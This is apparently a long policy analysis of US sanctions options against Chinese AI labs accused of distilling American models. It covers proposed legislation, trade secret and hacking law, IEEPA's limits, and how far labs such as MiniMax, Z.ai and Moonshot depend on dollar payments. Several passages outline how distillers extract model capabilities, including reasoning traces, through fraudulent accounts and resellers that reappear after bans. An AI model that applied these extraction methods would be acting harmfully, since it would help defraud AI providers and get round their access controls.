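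PAIPA covers the thief, companies that knowingly benefited from the theft or gave it significant support, and the chief executives and directors of such companies. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The sanctions are mandatory once the president identifies a violator, but he can avoid sanctioning a lab by not identifying it as one.

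### The bill in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. The bill would remove the need to call model outputs trade secrets. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break the owner's terms against training on its outputs.

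Any one of these is enough, so a lab that used its real name and paid for its access could commit an attack just by breaking the terms of service. American AI companies write those terms, so they would help decide which foreign competitors the government could sanction. The bill also covers attackers outside China and Russia. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, so a French or Indian lab could qualify.

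Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the attackers and the resellers who help them. It would publish the attackers' names on a new list. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add companies found in later reviews to the Entity List.

Under the sanctions section, the president "may" use IEEPA to block the property of the companies identified. In a follow-up article in Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Khawam defends this discretion because it lets the president bargain, for instance by delaying sanctions if a lab agrees to stop.

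The section may add little to the president's existing powers. It does not waive IEEPA's requirement for a national emergency, so he might have to declare one anyway, and with an emergency he could block the labs without the bill. Unlike CISADA, the 2010 law on Iran, the section does not threaten foreign banks. If a lab paid its Malaysian landlord in yuan, the Treasury could not use the section to punish the bank in Kuala Lumpur that handled the payment. The section does adopt IEEPA's penalties for causing a violation, so a company that hid a blocked lab's role in a dollar payment could face a case like the one against SCG Plastics.

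The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. His text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) would put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department but keep the sanctions optional. A proposed amendment may not get a vote, because the House Rules Committee chooses which ones reach the floor.

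Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Act. If the Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

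The unanimous committee vote suggests that opposition to the basic idea is weak, though the details are in dispute. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing law is probably inadequate against large-scale extraction, but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

### Are a model's answers trade secrets?

To use PAIPA against a lab for distillation, the government would have to find that the lab took trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim based on distillation is "very unlikely" to succeed. The owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, but AI companies sell their models' answers to anyone with an account. The weights and source code are secret, but a distiller does not obtain them.

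Fedasiuk replies that access to these models is not really public, because customers have to identify themselves, pay, stay within usage limits and accept terms of service. In his view, the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which a competitor can learn from millions of answers but not from any single one.

The appeals court in Atlanta accepted a somewhat similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife sold software based on its database of life insurance prices, and anyone could get a quote from its website. A competitor used a program to collect an enormous number of quotes. The court allowed Compulife's trade secret claim to proceed, even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer limit of the law because it involved a proprietary database and accusations of copied code. Scraping can reproduce much of a database exactly, whereas distillation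 gives the competitor a model that only behaves somewhat like the original.

Some of the facts may have changed since Sokhansanj wrote in July. He accepted that the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later the security agencies listed extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' methods, and in October Anthropic alleged that distillers had sought its models' reasoning traces. The trade secret argument would be much stronger if a lab had obtained reasoning that Anthropic hid from customers. Neither accusation establishes that this happened, because the distillers may have obtained only explanations that the model wrote out, which can differ from its hidden reasoning.

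The State Department could use PAIPA based on its own finding, without first winning a trade secret lawsuit. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but in March 2021 a federal judge suspended an American investment ban on Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, because the Pentagon had offered so little evidence of the company's military ties. The government dropped the listing behind the ban two months later. A PAIPA case against Moonshot would rest on an untested legal theory and on evidence largely from Moonshot's competitors. Khawam advises against starting with PAIPA partly because of the legal uncertainty.

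Sokhansanj also objects that if the government treats distillation as theft of trade secrets in a sanctions case, American AI companies could use the same theory against smaller competitors at home. He would rather prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which does not require them to treat a model's answers as anyone's property.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the hacking law as covering entry into parts of a computer system that are off limits to the user, so breaking the terms of service is generally not enough. But a distiller who returns under a false name after the company cuts off their access looks much more like an intruder. A prosecution on these facts would rarely lead to prison for anyone in China, but it could produce evidence for sanctions, as the cases against Ding and Williams did.

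### Informational materials and published weights

An exemption in IEEPA could protect AI models themselves. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" in any format, such as books, films and recordings.

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn, partly because the app carried informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. Congress later passed a law against TikTok that did not depend on IEEPA. A sanctions order that forbade Americans to download Kimi K3 could face the same objection, because the published weights are an existing file that people share for free.

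It is less clear whether the exemption covers a service that generates answers on request. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which discusses a related Commerce Department order of June 2026 restricting foreigners' access to Fable, describes the model and its answers as "arguably informational materials". At least one company has made this argument in court. But OFAC's usual rules exclude from the exemption any material that does not exist at the time of the transaction, which includes answers the model has yet to write.

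The Berman Amendment would do little to protect a lab's payments, because computing rent, salaries and chip purchases are not informational materials. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Bank A in New York would still have to freeze Moonshot's $10 million, even if Americans could still legally download K3.

Published weights might also fall outside the government's power to block property. In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, on the SDN list because North Korean hackers had used it. Tornado Cash ran partly on programs on the Ethereum network that nobody could change or switch off. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that these programs were not property under IEEPA. The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could control the programs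 or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

A copy of an open-weight model on a server in Texas resembles those programs in one way, since Moonshot cannot recall or delete it. But Moonshot may still hold rights in the model. It released Kimi K2 under a licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. A court could treat that licence as a property interest, although whether copyright protects model weights at all is unsettled. The New Orleans court's decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so judges elsewhere could disagree.

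*Van Loon* would not help a lab keep its bank account. The court distinguished programs that nobody controls from the people and organisations behind them, whose property OFAC can block. A lab has a legal owner, employees and money in banks. The decision could matter a great deal, however, to American companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. They pay the lab nothing, but they might need a licence to continue if its weights were blocked property.

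### How far to go, and how soon

Khawam proposes to increase the pressure on the labs in three stages:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It needs only reasonable cause to believe that they acted against US national security or foreign policy interests.
2. The president declares an emergency under IEEPA and forbids American cloud companies to rent the labs computing for training. The Treasury blocks the property of resellers who supplied false accounts and of individual executives and engineers who ran the campaigns. It also adds the labs to the NS-CMIC list, which bans American investment.
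3. If the labs continue, the Treasury blocks the labs themselves and threatens foreign cloud companies and data centres that serve them.

Dollar clearing becomes the main source of pressure only at the third stage. The lab's landlord in Malaysia would then have to choose between doing business with the lab and keeping its own access to the US financial system. Khawam wants to delay this step because blocking China's leading labs without warning could provoke retaliation and would leave the United States with few further threats to make.

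He would also tell the labs that the pressure would be reduced if they ended their distillation campaigns and dismantled the networks of false accounts. This demand is narrower than those the United States made of Iran after 2018, so by Drezner's standards it is more likely to succeed. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a lab could close its own accounts and buy the same data from a company in a third country, and Anthropic might not know who the final customer was.

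Fedasiuk also supports sanctions, but only against labs that obtained access by fraud, not those that train on the open internet or on models whose owners allow it. Before sanctioning anyone, he wants the US government's AI testing centre or a similar independent body to learn to verify distillation attacks itself. The September advisory partly meets this demand, since three government agencies signed it, but its mistakes about dates suggest that officials still need better checks. Sanctions would be meant to make the next campaign slower and more expensive, and he does not expect them to remove published models from circulation.

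Sokhansanj is more cautious and thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. He says the government should first find out how much distillation adds to a model's dangerous abilities, and whether people could get the same help from existing open-weight models. In the meantime, it could help AI companies share information about false accounts without fear of antitrust law. An article in Lawfare raises a different problem, arguing that tighter export controls make Chinese firms more dependent on their government for resources and therefore more willing to follow its priorities.

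Sokhansanj's argument for waiting is strong against sanctions on whole labs, because the public evidence does not show how much any of them gained, but weaker against sanctions on the people who sell the false accounts. The sellers' conduct is fraudulent however much the labs learned, and blocking them would not require a court to decide whether Claude's answers are secret. The main drawback is that sellers are easy to replace. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

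The resellers may be easier to trace than the labs because somebody has to pay the American companies for the subscriptions and millions of exchanges. US investigators can demand records from the American banks and card companies that handle these payments, and the records could help identify a reseller even if its customers in China pay it only in yuan.

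## Which AI developers depend on dollar payments, and for what?

Blocking sanctions would hurt some AI labs far more than others. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, made 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026 and keeps part of its cash in US dollars. DeepSeek built its early models with money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's Chinese hedge fund. A developer can depend on dollars in six main ways, each involving a different company or bank that could refuse to serve it.

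| What the developer does | Who is on the other side | Who would have to refuse | Could another currency replace the dollar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to foreign customers | Subscribers and businesses, often through a card network, app store or cloud company | The American card network or store, in any currency | Only if customers also change how they pay |
| Rents computing abroad | A data-centre operator or reseller | The operator's bank | Yes, if the operator and its bank agree |
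| Buys chips and servers | Usually a Chinese manufacturer or trader | Nobody for a purchase inside China; the importer's or exporter's bank at the border | Yes inside China, less easily for imports |
| Sells shares | Investors, now mostly in Hong Kong | American investors, and brokers with US business | Yes, Hong Kong dollars or yuan |
| Borrows in dollars | Bondholders and banks worldwide | The bank that passes on interest and repayments | Yes for new debt, not for existing bonds |
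| Employs people abroad | Staff in local offices | The local bank | Yes, since most salaries are in local currency |

### Sales to foreign customers

A Chinese lab can depend on American companies even for payments that involve no dollars. If a designer in Berlin pays the lab €20 a month with a Visa card, her bank is German and the lab's bank may be in Singapore, but Visa is American and could not process a payment to a blocked lab in any currency. The same applies to Mastercard, and to Apple and Google when customers subscribe through a phone app. Apple pays developers up to 45 days after the end of each month, so a sudden sanctions listing would also freeze a month or two of the lab's revenue from Apple.

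Business customers have more ways to pay. A German software company whose programs send requests to the lab's model through an API can pay its bill by bank transfer in euros. Without secondary sanctions, its bank could lawfully make the transfer, though many banks would probably refuse anyway.

Some customers never pay the lab directly. OpenRouter, an American company, lets programmers use models from many developers through one account. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model there and on a coding service called OpenCode before releasing it in August 2026. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports more than 62 trillion tokens of use on the two services in six days. Such figures are a poor guide to foreign income because companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers usually pay the lab nothing.

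MiniMax earned $70.8 million of its $116.6 million revenue (61%) outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The foreign share was 71.8% a year earlier and fell only because Chinese sales grew even faster than foreign sales. About 37% of all revenue came from MiniMax's own AI products, which earn most of their money from consumer subscriptions, according to Reuters' *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth* (2026). MiniMax does not disclose how much of this revenue passes through app stores and card networks.

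MiniMax could lose all its foreign customers and still continue its research for some time. It keeps about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. If that margin is the same abroad, foreign customers contributed less than $13 million towards its other expenses, which included $297 million for research and development.

Investors pay for nearly all of that research. In July MiniMax raised about $2 billion in Hong Kong, roughly seven times what it had spent on research in the previous six months. Losing foreign customers would probably do harm mainly by making investors less willing to invest more.

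### Rented computing abroad

Foreign computing costs much more than most start-ups earn abroad, and operators usually price it in dollars. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an index that put the price of renting one Nvidia B300 chip at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting 10,000 chips would cost about $630 million a year, though large customers on long contracts generally pay less.

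A Malaysian data center operator pays for electricity and staff in ringgit, but it needs dollars to buy Nvidia servers and often to repay the loans that financed them. If a Chinese lab paid in yuan, the operator would have to find a bank to exchange the money and would lose money if the yuan fell. It might accept yuan in return for a higher rent, if its own bank would take the payment.

Moonshot appears to depend especially heavily on foreign computing. People familiar with the company told reporters that without foreign computing, the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more. Johnson reports that when Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation in July, he also said it had trained its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, either newly acquired or in Thailand. Kratsios did not explain who owned the servers or how Moonshot paid for them.

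Z.ai probably also planned to use some foreign capacity. One of the people quoted by The Business Times said new US restrictions on overseas computing could delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. At the end of June, Z.ai owed suppliers 1.43 billion yuan for computing. It had also paid 1.24 billion yuan in advance for computing and other services, more than ten times as much as six months earlier. Z.ai does not say how much of this went abroad. Any prepaid foreign computing would give it some time to adjust if its banks stopped serving it.

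MiniMax also does not disclose where its rented computers are. It has an agreement to buy cloud services from Alibaba until the end of 2028, but Alibaba runs data centres in China and abroad. MiniMax could therefore pay Alibaba in yuan for computers in Singapore, with Alibaba handling the foreign costs.

Large groups can also put a company between themselves and the data centre. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the local conglomerate YTL. If the intermediary pays the operator, the operator's bank may never see the Chinese group's name. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using advanced Nvidia chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection, which suggests such arrangements are not limited to countries with weak controls.

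ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, may have the largest foreign computing bill. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that it planned to spend about $6.8 billion abroad that year on capacity for training AI models. ByteDance disputed the report and has not published its own figure.

Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences in order to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips abroad. An operator of those chips may now have to refuse a Chinese lab even if its bank would accept the payment. Payment sanctions would be a second barrier to the largest rentals.

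### Chips and equipment

A lab in China usually buys its servers in yuan from a Chinese manufacturer or trader. Another company pays dollars for any imported chips in those servers, often one or two sales before the lab's purchase. If OFAC blocked the lab but not the importer, the New York bank handling the importer's payment would find no blocked name unless the documents identified the lab as the final customer.

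Z.ai does not need dollars to buy Chinese chips. It says it runs its models on more than 100,000 of them, and that for coding work they now cost about as much per token as mainstream imported chips. The claim applies only to running finished models, which is generally easier than training new ones. Sanctions were probably not Z.ai's only reason for switching. Demand for computing had exceeded supply since February, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), so Z.ai needed whatever chips it could get.

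Chinese chipmakers buy machines and materials from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries. Sanctions on those purchases would have to target the chipmakers or their suppliers, because the payments don't go through an AI lab's bank account.

### Shares, bonds and bank balances

Much of the money for China's AI start-ups now arrives in Hong Kong dollars. Hong Kong keeps its currency at a nearly fixed rate to the US dollar, but local banks settle payments in it under Hong Kong law, without needing a bank in New York. In July 2026, Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling shares through the Hong Kong arm of China International Capital Corporation, a state-controlled investment bank. In September, Z.ai announced plans to raise about $5 billion more from shares and convertible bonds, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026).

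Blocking sanctions would exclude American buyers and deter many international funds. Chinese state funds helped replace SenseTime's American investors in 2021, but Z.ai's July sale was more than five times as large as SenseTime's.

Labs can also raise yuan. SenseTime's Hong Kong shares already trade in both Hong Kong dollars and yuan, as the two stock codes on its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) show. In June Z.ai proposed a second listing on the Sci-Tech Board, Shanghai's market for technology companies, in *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), which it published under its old name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

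There is plenty of money in China for AI companies to compete for. Those in Beijing alone raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The city gives no breakdown by currency, so some of this may have come from abroad.

A listed company also needs an auditor. KPMG reviewed Z.ai's latest accounts, and Ernst & Young reviewed MiniMax's. The two auditors' Hong Kong firms are legally separate from the American ones but belong to the same global networks, which left Russia in 2022. A lab whose auditor resigned would have to find a replacement quickly, because the Hong Kong exchange can suspend trading in a company that does not publish its results.

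Dollar bonds are mainly a concern for the large groups. In November 2024 Alibaba sold $2.65 billion of dollar bonds and 17 billion yuan of yuan bonds at the same time, so a borrower of its size can replace the dollar in new debt, though not easily in bonds it has already sold. If the United States blocked Alibaba, the bank that passes its interest payments to bondholders would have to stop, and Alibaba could default even though it had the money to pay. Many of the investors who lost money would be American, so OFAC would probably issue a general licence for the payments.

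MiniMax borrowed in Hong Kong dollars instead, selling HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds in July. Holders can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$335 each or have them repaid in 2027. If sanctions pushed the share price well below that, nearly all the holders would want cash, about $830 million in total. MiniMax had $1.3 billion of cash and investments even before the July sale, so it could probably pay. But repaying them would use up money it had raised partly for research, when new investors were hard to find.

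Both MiniMax and Z.ai hold some of their cash in US dollars, though neither discloses how much or at which banks. This exposure is the easiest to remove, because a lab that expects sanctions can exchange its dollars for yuan in a few days. If sanctions come first, an American bank will freeze the money. A Chinese bank might leave the balance in the lab's account but be unable to send it through New York.

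### Foreign staff

Z.ai has offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. It would normally pay staff there in local currency, such as pounds or ringgit. If the United States sanctioned Z.ai, British law would not require a British bank to freeze the company's payroll account, but the bank might close it to avoid trouble with the United States.

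The sums spent on staff are small. MiniMax's entire workforce of 568 people cost $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, with over a third of that paid in shares. The total was less than a quarter of its research budget. A lab could lose a foreign office without losing much of its spending power, though the office's staff might be hard to replace.

American staff are a separate problem because US citizens generally may not work for a blocked company, wherever they live and whatever currency they are paid in. The chip industry provides a partial precedent. In October 2022, the United States restricted American citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, and within days some Chinese companies told their American engineers to stop work.

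### Seven Chinese developers compared

The table combines published accounts with press reports. Foreign revenue means revenue from outside mainland China. For Alibaba and Tencent, the figures cover only their main foreign businesses. Most of each large group's foreign revenue has little to do with AI.

| Developer | Foreign share of revenue | Computing abroad | Money and its currency |
|---|---|---|---|
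| MiniMax | 60.8% (first half of 2026) | Not disclosed | Shares and convertible bonds in Hong Kong dollars; bank loans mainly in yuan |
| Z.ai | Not disclosed for 2026; at least 9.8% in the first half of 2025 | Probably some; amount unknown | Shares in Hong Kong dollars; bank loans mainly in yuan; Shanghai listing proposed |
| Moonshot | No published accounts | Heavy use reported (November 2026); Thailand alleged | Private investors, including Alibaba; currency split unknown |
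| DeepSeek | No published accounts | Unknown | Originally its founder's hedge fund in China |
| Alibaba | About 13%, from international commerce (year to March 2025) | Malaysia reported (2026) | Shares in New York and Hong Kong; bonds in dollars and yuan |
| Tencent | About 9%, from games abroad (2024) | Japan reported (December 2025) | Shares in Hong Kong; bonds in dollars and yuan |
| ByteDance | About a quarter reported (2024) | Large spending reported (2025) but disputed | Private, with large foreign shareholders; loans in dollars |

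Z.ai's figure for 2025 is a minimum because it covers only sales of models that customers installed on their own machines. Almost all the foreign customers for these models were in Malaysia and Singapore. Z.ai now gets 86.5% of its revenue from cloud and API sales, which grew 28-fold in a year. It does not say where those customers are, so it could depend on foreign sales nearly as much as MiniMax does, or much less.

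Part of Alibaba's 13% comes from Chinese exporters who pay to advertise on its wholesale site, so a loss of foreign banking would not directly affect all of it.

### Start-ups, large groups and labs funded at home

Start-ups with many foreign customers, such as MiniMax, could lose a large part of their revenue within weeks. They also have less political weight than Alibaba, and few banks would risk losing a New York account to serve them. But these start-ups already lose so much money that they depend more on investors than on customers. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June and has since fallen by nearly half. If sanctions had caused a similar fall just before the July share sale, Z.ai would have had to sell about twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

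Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have far more dollar business to lose, but also far more yuan income to replace it with. Tencent's revenue in 2024 was 660 billion yuan. Even if it had lost all its foreign game sales, the remaining 600 billion yuan would have been more than 280 times what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026. Sanctions could badly hurt a company like this without leaving its AI laboratory short of money, although the laboratory might still lose access to foreign computing.

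Sanctions on Chinese AI developers would also hurt many people outside China. Tencent owns Riot Games, the Los Angeles company that makes League of Legends, one of the world's most popular video games. If OFAC blocked Tencent, its 50 percent rule would automatically block Riot too, and American players could no longer pay an American company without a licence. If OFAC blocked Alibaba, the rule would not reach MiniMax, because Alibaba owns only about 11% of it, but MiniMax would still have to worry about its cloud supplier.

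DeepSeek is the best-known lab built with domestic money. Its hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022, so sanctions today could not stop that payment. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a newer model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If so, the dollars most likely went to smugglers or their suppliers, and DeepSeek does not pay monthly rent to a foreign data centre.

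DeepSeek sells API access to foreign customers at dollar prices, and blocking sanctions would make those sales much harder. But DeepSeek was developing models before it had any such customers. Labs that sell mainly to Chinese companies and local governments depend even less on dollar payments, since their income and costs are in yuan.

### Developers in allied countries

AI developers in Europe, Israel, Japan and the Gulf often depend on the United States more than Chinese developers do. They buy American chips openly, rent from American cloud companies and raise money from American funds. Their main protection from financial sanctions is their governments' partnership with the United States.

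Mistral, France's leading AI developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the investment, and Nvidia and several American venture funds also took part. Mistral can pay its staff and electricity bills in euros, but if the United States blocked it, American shareholders, cloud companies and chip suppliers would have to stop dealing with it. In Israel, AI21 Labs, which develops language models, took money from Google and Nvidia in 2023. Many other Israeli start-ups have a parent company in Delaware, which must obey US sanctions because it is an American company.

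Sakana AI in Tokyo has Japanese and American investors. It could raise yen at home and has large Japanese customers, so it might survive the loss of dollars better than a start-up in a smaller country. But Japanese banks have large American businesses and would be unlikely to keep serving Sakana if doing so put those businesses at risk.

The Gulf is the region most tied to the dollar. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fix their currencies to it and receive most of their oil income in it. Yet when Washington wanted G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to move away from Chinese technology, it did not need to threaten the company's banks. G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. When a partner wants American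 chips, Washington can bargain over export licences instead of threatening the partner's access to banking.

US law does not exempt companies in friendly countries from export controls or sanctions. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on the Entity List. In March 2024 OFAC went further and imposed blocking sanctions on the spyware group Intellexa, including companies in Greece, Ireland and Hungary. Both had sold tools that governments used to spy on journalists and officials. An AI developer accused of enabling similar abuses could face the same measures, though a national champion such as Mistral would have a much more powerful defender.

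The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, gives some idea of how blocking sanctions would affect a target in Europe. The United States sanctioned him in August 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts, and that some European banks had too, even though he was not dealing in dollars. An AI lab has lawyers and far more money than a judge, but it also depends on many more suppliers.

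### Exposure, capability and danger

A lab's dollar exposure depends on where its customers, landlords and investors are. Its models' abilities also depend on its researchers, its training methods and the computing it already has. MiniMax has the highest published foreign share of revenue of the seven Chinese developers, but it is not necessarily the most advanced. Moonshot uses foreign computing heavily, yet it ranked its own Kimi K3 model behind two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Johnson notes.

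A developer with more dangerous models may be less exposed to dollar restrictions. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding security flaws in source code, though it did worse at exploiting complex ones, according to The Standard. These skills can help attackers as well as people repairing software. Z.ai runs models on Chinese chips, borrows mainly in yuan and hopes to list in Shanghai, so it may be harder to restrain through payments than MiniMax, which earns part of its foreign income from video-making tools.

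Developers that publish no financial accounts may depend least on dollar payments. A Chinese military laboratory, for example, could use the defence budget to train a model for cyber attacks on computers it already owns. It would have no foreign subscribers and rent no data centres abroad, so blocking by OFAC would not interrupt any of its payments.

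## Can AI developers pay and be paid without the dollar?

A lab that loses access to dollars can offer its Malaysian landlord about 67 million yuan instead of the $10 million it owes. The lab's bank then has to tell the landlord's bank that money is coming and who it is for, which is messaging. Some institution has to lower one bank's balance and raise the other's, which is settlement. The landlord also has to be willing to hold the yuan or find someone who will exchange them.

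Messaging is by far the easiest part of the payment system to replace, though news reports about "alternatives to SWIFT" often treat all the parts as one problem. Russia started building SPFS, its own financial messaging system, after Western countries first threatened to disconnect it from SWIFT in 2014, according to RIA Novosti. Russian banks now have to use SPFS for transfers inside the country. It has spread slowly abroad. About 160 foreign banks had joined by early 2024, while SWIFT connects more than 11,500 institutions. In November 2024 OFAC warned that it would treat joining SPFS as a red flag, so a foreign bank that joined to escape American pressure would face more of it.

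SPFS also can't settle payments. A Russian bank that uses it to send a payment message to Shanghai still needs a yuan account at a Chinese bank willing to debit it.

Even when payment messages and settlement work without the dollar, the seller may be left with a currency it cannot use. This happened to Russia when it sold oil to India. India bought far more from Russia than it sold there, and paid partly in rupees. In May 2023 Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks and could not use them.

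| Means of payment | Does it carry the message? | Does it settle the payment? | What the seller ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFS | Yes | No | Whatever the banks' own accounts provide |
| CIPS | Partly; SWIFT often carries it | Yes | Yuan |
| mBridge | Yes | Yes | A central bank's digital currency, nearly always the yuan |
| Dollar stablecoin | Yes | Yes | A private company's promise to pay dollars |
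| A7A5 | Yes | Yes | A claim on roubles in a Russian bank |
| Netting | No | Yes, by cancelling debts | Its own currency |
| Barter | No | Yes | Goods |

### CIPS

Cross-border yuan payments never had to go through New York. Before October 2015, banks sent the payment instructions over SWIFT and the money moved through China's domestic payment system (Yicai Global, 2025). That month, China opened CIPS, a system built specifically for these payments.

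Direct participants in CIPS hold accounts in the system. GMT8 Press (2025) reports that under the central bank's revised rules these accounts earn no interest, can't be overdrawn and must be empty at the end of the day. Indirect participants have no account and use CIPS through a direct participant. At the end of August 2026 there were 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026).

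Suppose the lab's Shanghai bank is a direct participant in CIPS and the landlord's bank in Kuala Lumpur is an indirect one, with a yuan account at the Malaysian arm of a Chinese state bank. CIPS moves 67 million yuan from the Shanghai bank's account to the state bank's. The state bank then credits the Kuala Lumpur bank and notifies it, probably over SWIFT, and the Kuala Lumpur bank credits the landlord. No American bank can freeze the money because none handles it.

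CIPS handled about 180 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Boundary Advisors' *The Long March of the Renminbi*. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in just the first ten months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That is roughly $135 billion per working day, or about 6% of what CHIPS carries. Much of it is unrelated to trade, since Goldman Sachs, also cited by 凤凰网, found that bond investment made up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions.

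Volumes also vary from month to month. FXC Intelligence (2026) puts the daily average at a record 920.5 billion yuan in March, when the war with Iran raised demand for yuan to pay for oil, and at 674 billion in May. The average payment in March was about 26 million yuan, so the lab's rent would be larger than average but not remarkable.

How much CIPS still depends on SWIFT is uncertain. Only direct participants can exchange messages inside CIPS, and Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, estimates that SWIFT messages accompanied about 80% of CIPS payments in 2022. Since 2024 the number of direct participants has grown by more than half. Over the same period, the yuan's share of SWIFT payments fell from a peak of 4.74% in July 2024 to 2.95% in October 2026, while total CIPS volumes rose. Steil infers that yuan payments have moved off SWIFT rather than disappeared.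 This is plausible, but these two trends don't prove it, and FXC Intelligence says that CIPS still relies on SWIFT for a large proportion of its messages.

Steil worries that the shift weakens the American threat to cut foreign banks off from SWIFT. That threat matters less to an AI lab than the threat against correspondent accounts, which works the same way whichever network carries the message. But the shift would hide some payments from Washington. Bloomberg's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) notes that Chinese banks can use yuan transactions to make their dealings less visible to American authorities.

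The Kuala Lumpur bank in the example still knows who paid and still has customers who need dollars. When third-country banks cut back on Russian business in 2024, most of the payments from Russia to China that they refused were already in yuan.

### mBridge and the digital yuan

mBridge tries to remove the chain of correspondent accounts altogether. Each participating central bank issues a digital version of its currency on a shared ledger, and commercial banks transfer these to one another directly. An entry on the ledger is both the message and the settlement, so the payment is complete within seconds.

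The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed mBridge with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Switzerland and owned by central banks. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2024. On 31 October the BIS announced that it was leaving, days after a summit of the BRICS countries in Russia had drawn attention to ways of paying without dollars. Agustín Carstens, who then ran the BIS, said that the project was mature enough to continue without it and was not a means of avoiding sanctions. Whatever the reason for the departure, the project lost the only partner that also had a duty to Western central banks.

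The Standard's *China-led cross-border digital currency platform sees surge* reports an estimate by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that mBridge had processed $55.5 billion in just over 4,000 payments, about 95% of it in digital yuan. A Chinese central bank official later put the total higher, at close to 500 billion yuan ($69 billion) between June 2024 and the end of 2025, and said that 49 commercial banks had joined (Kim 2026, *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*). Even that total, built up over about 18 months, is about 3% of what CHIPS carries in a day.

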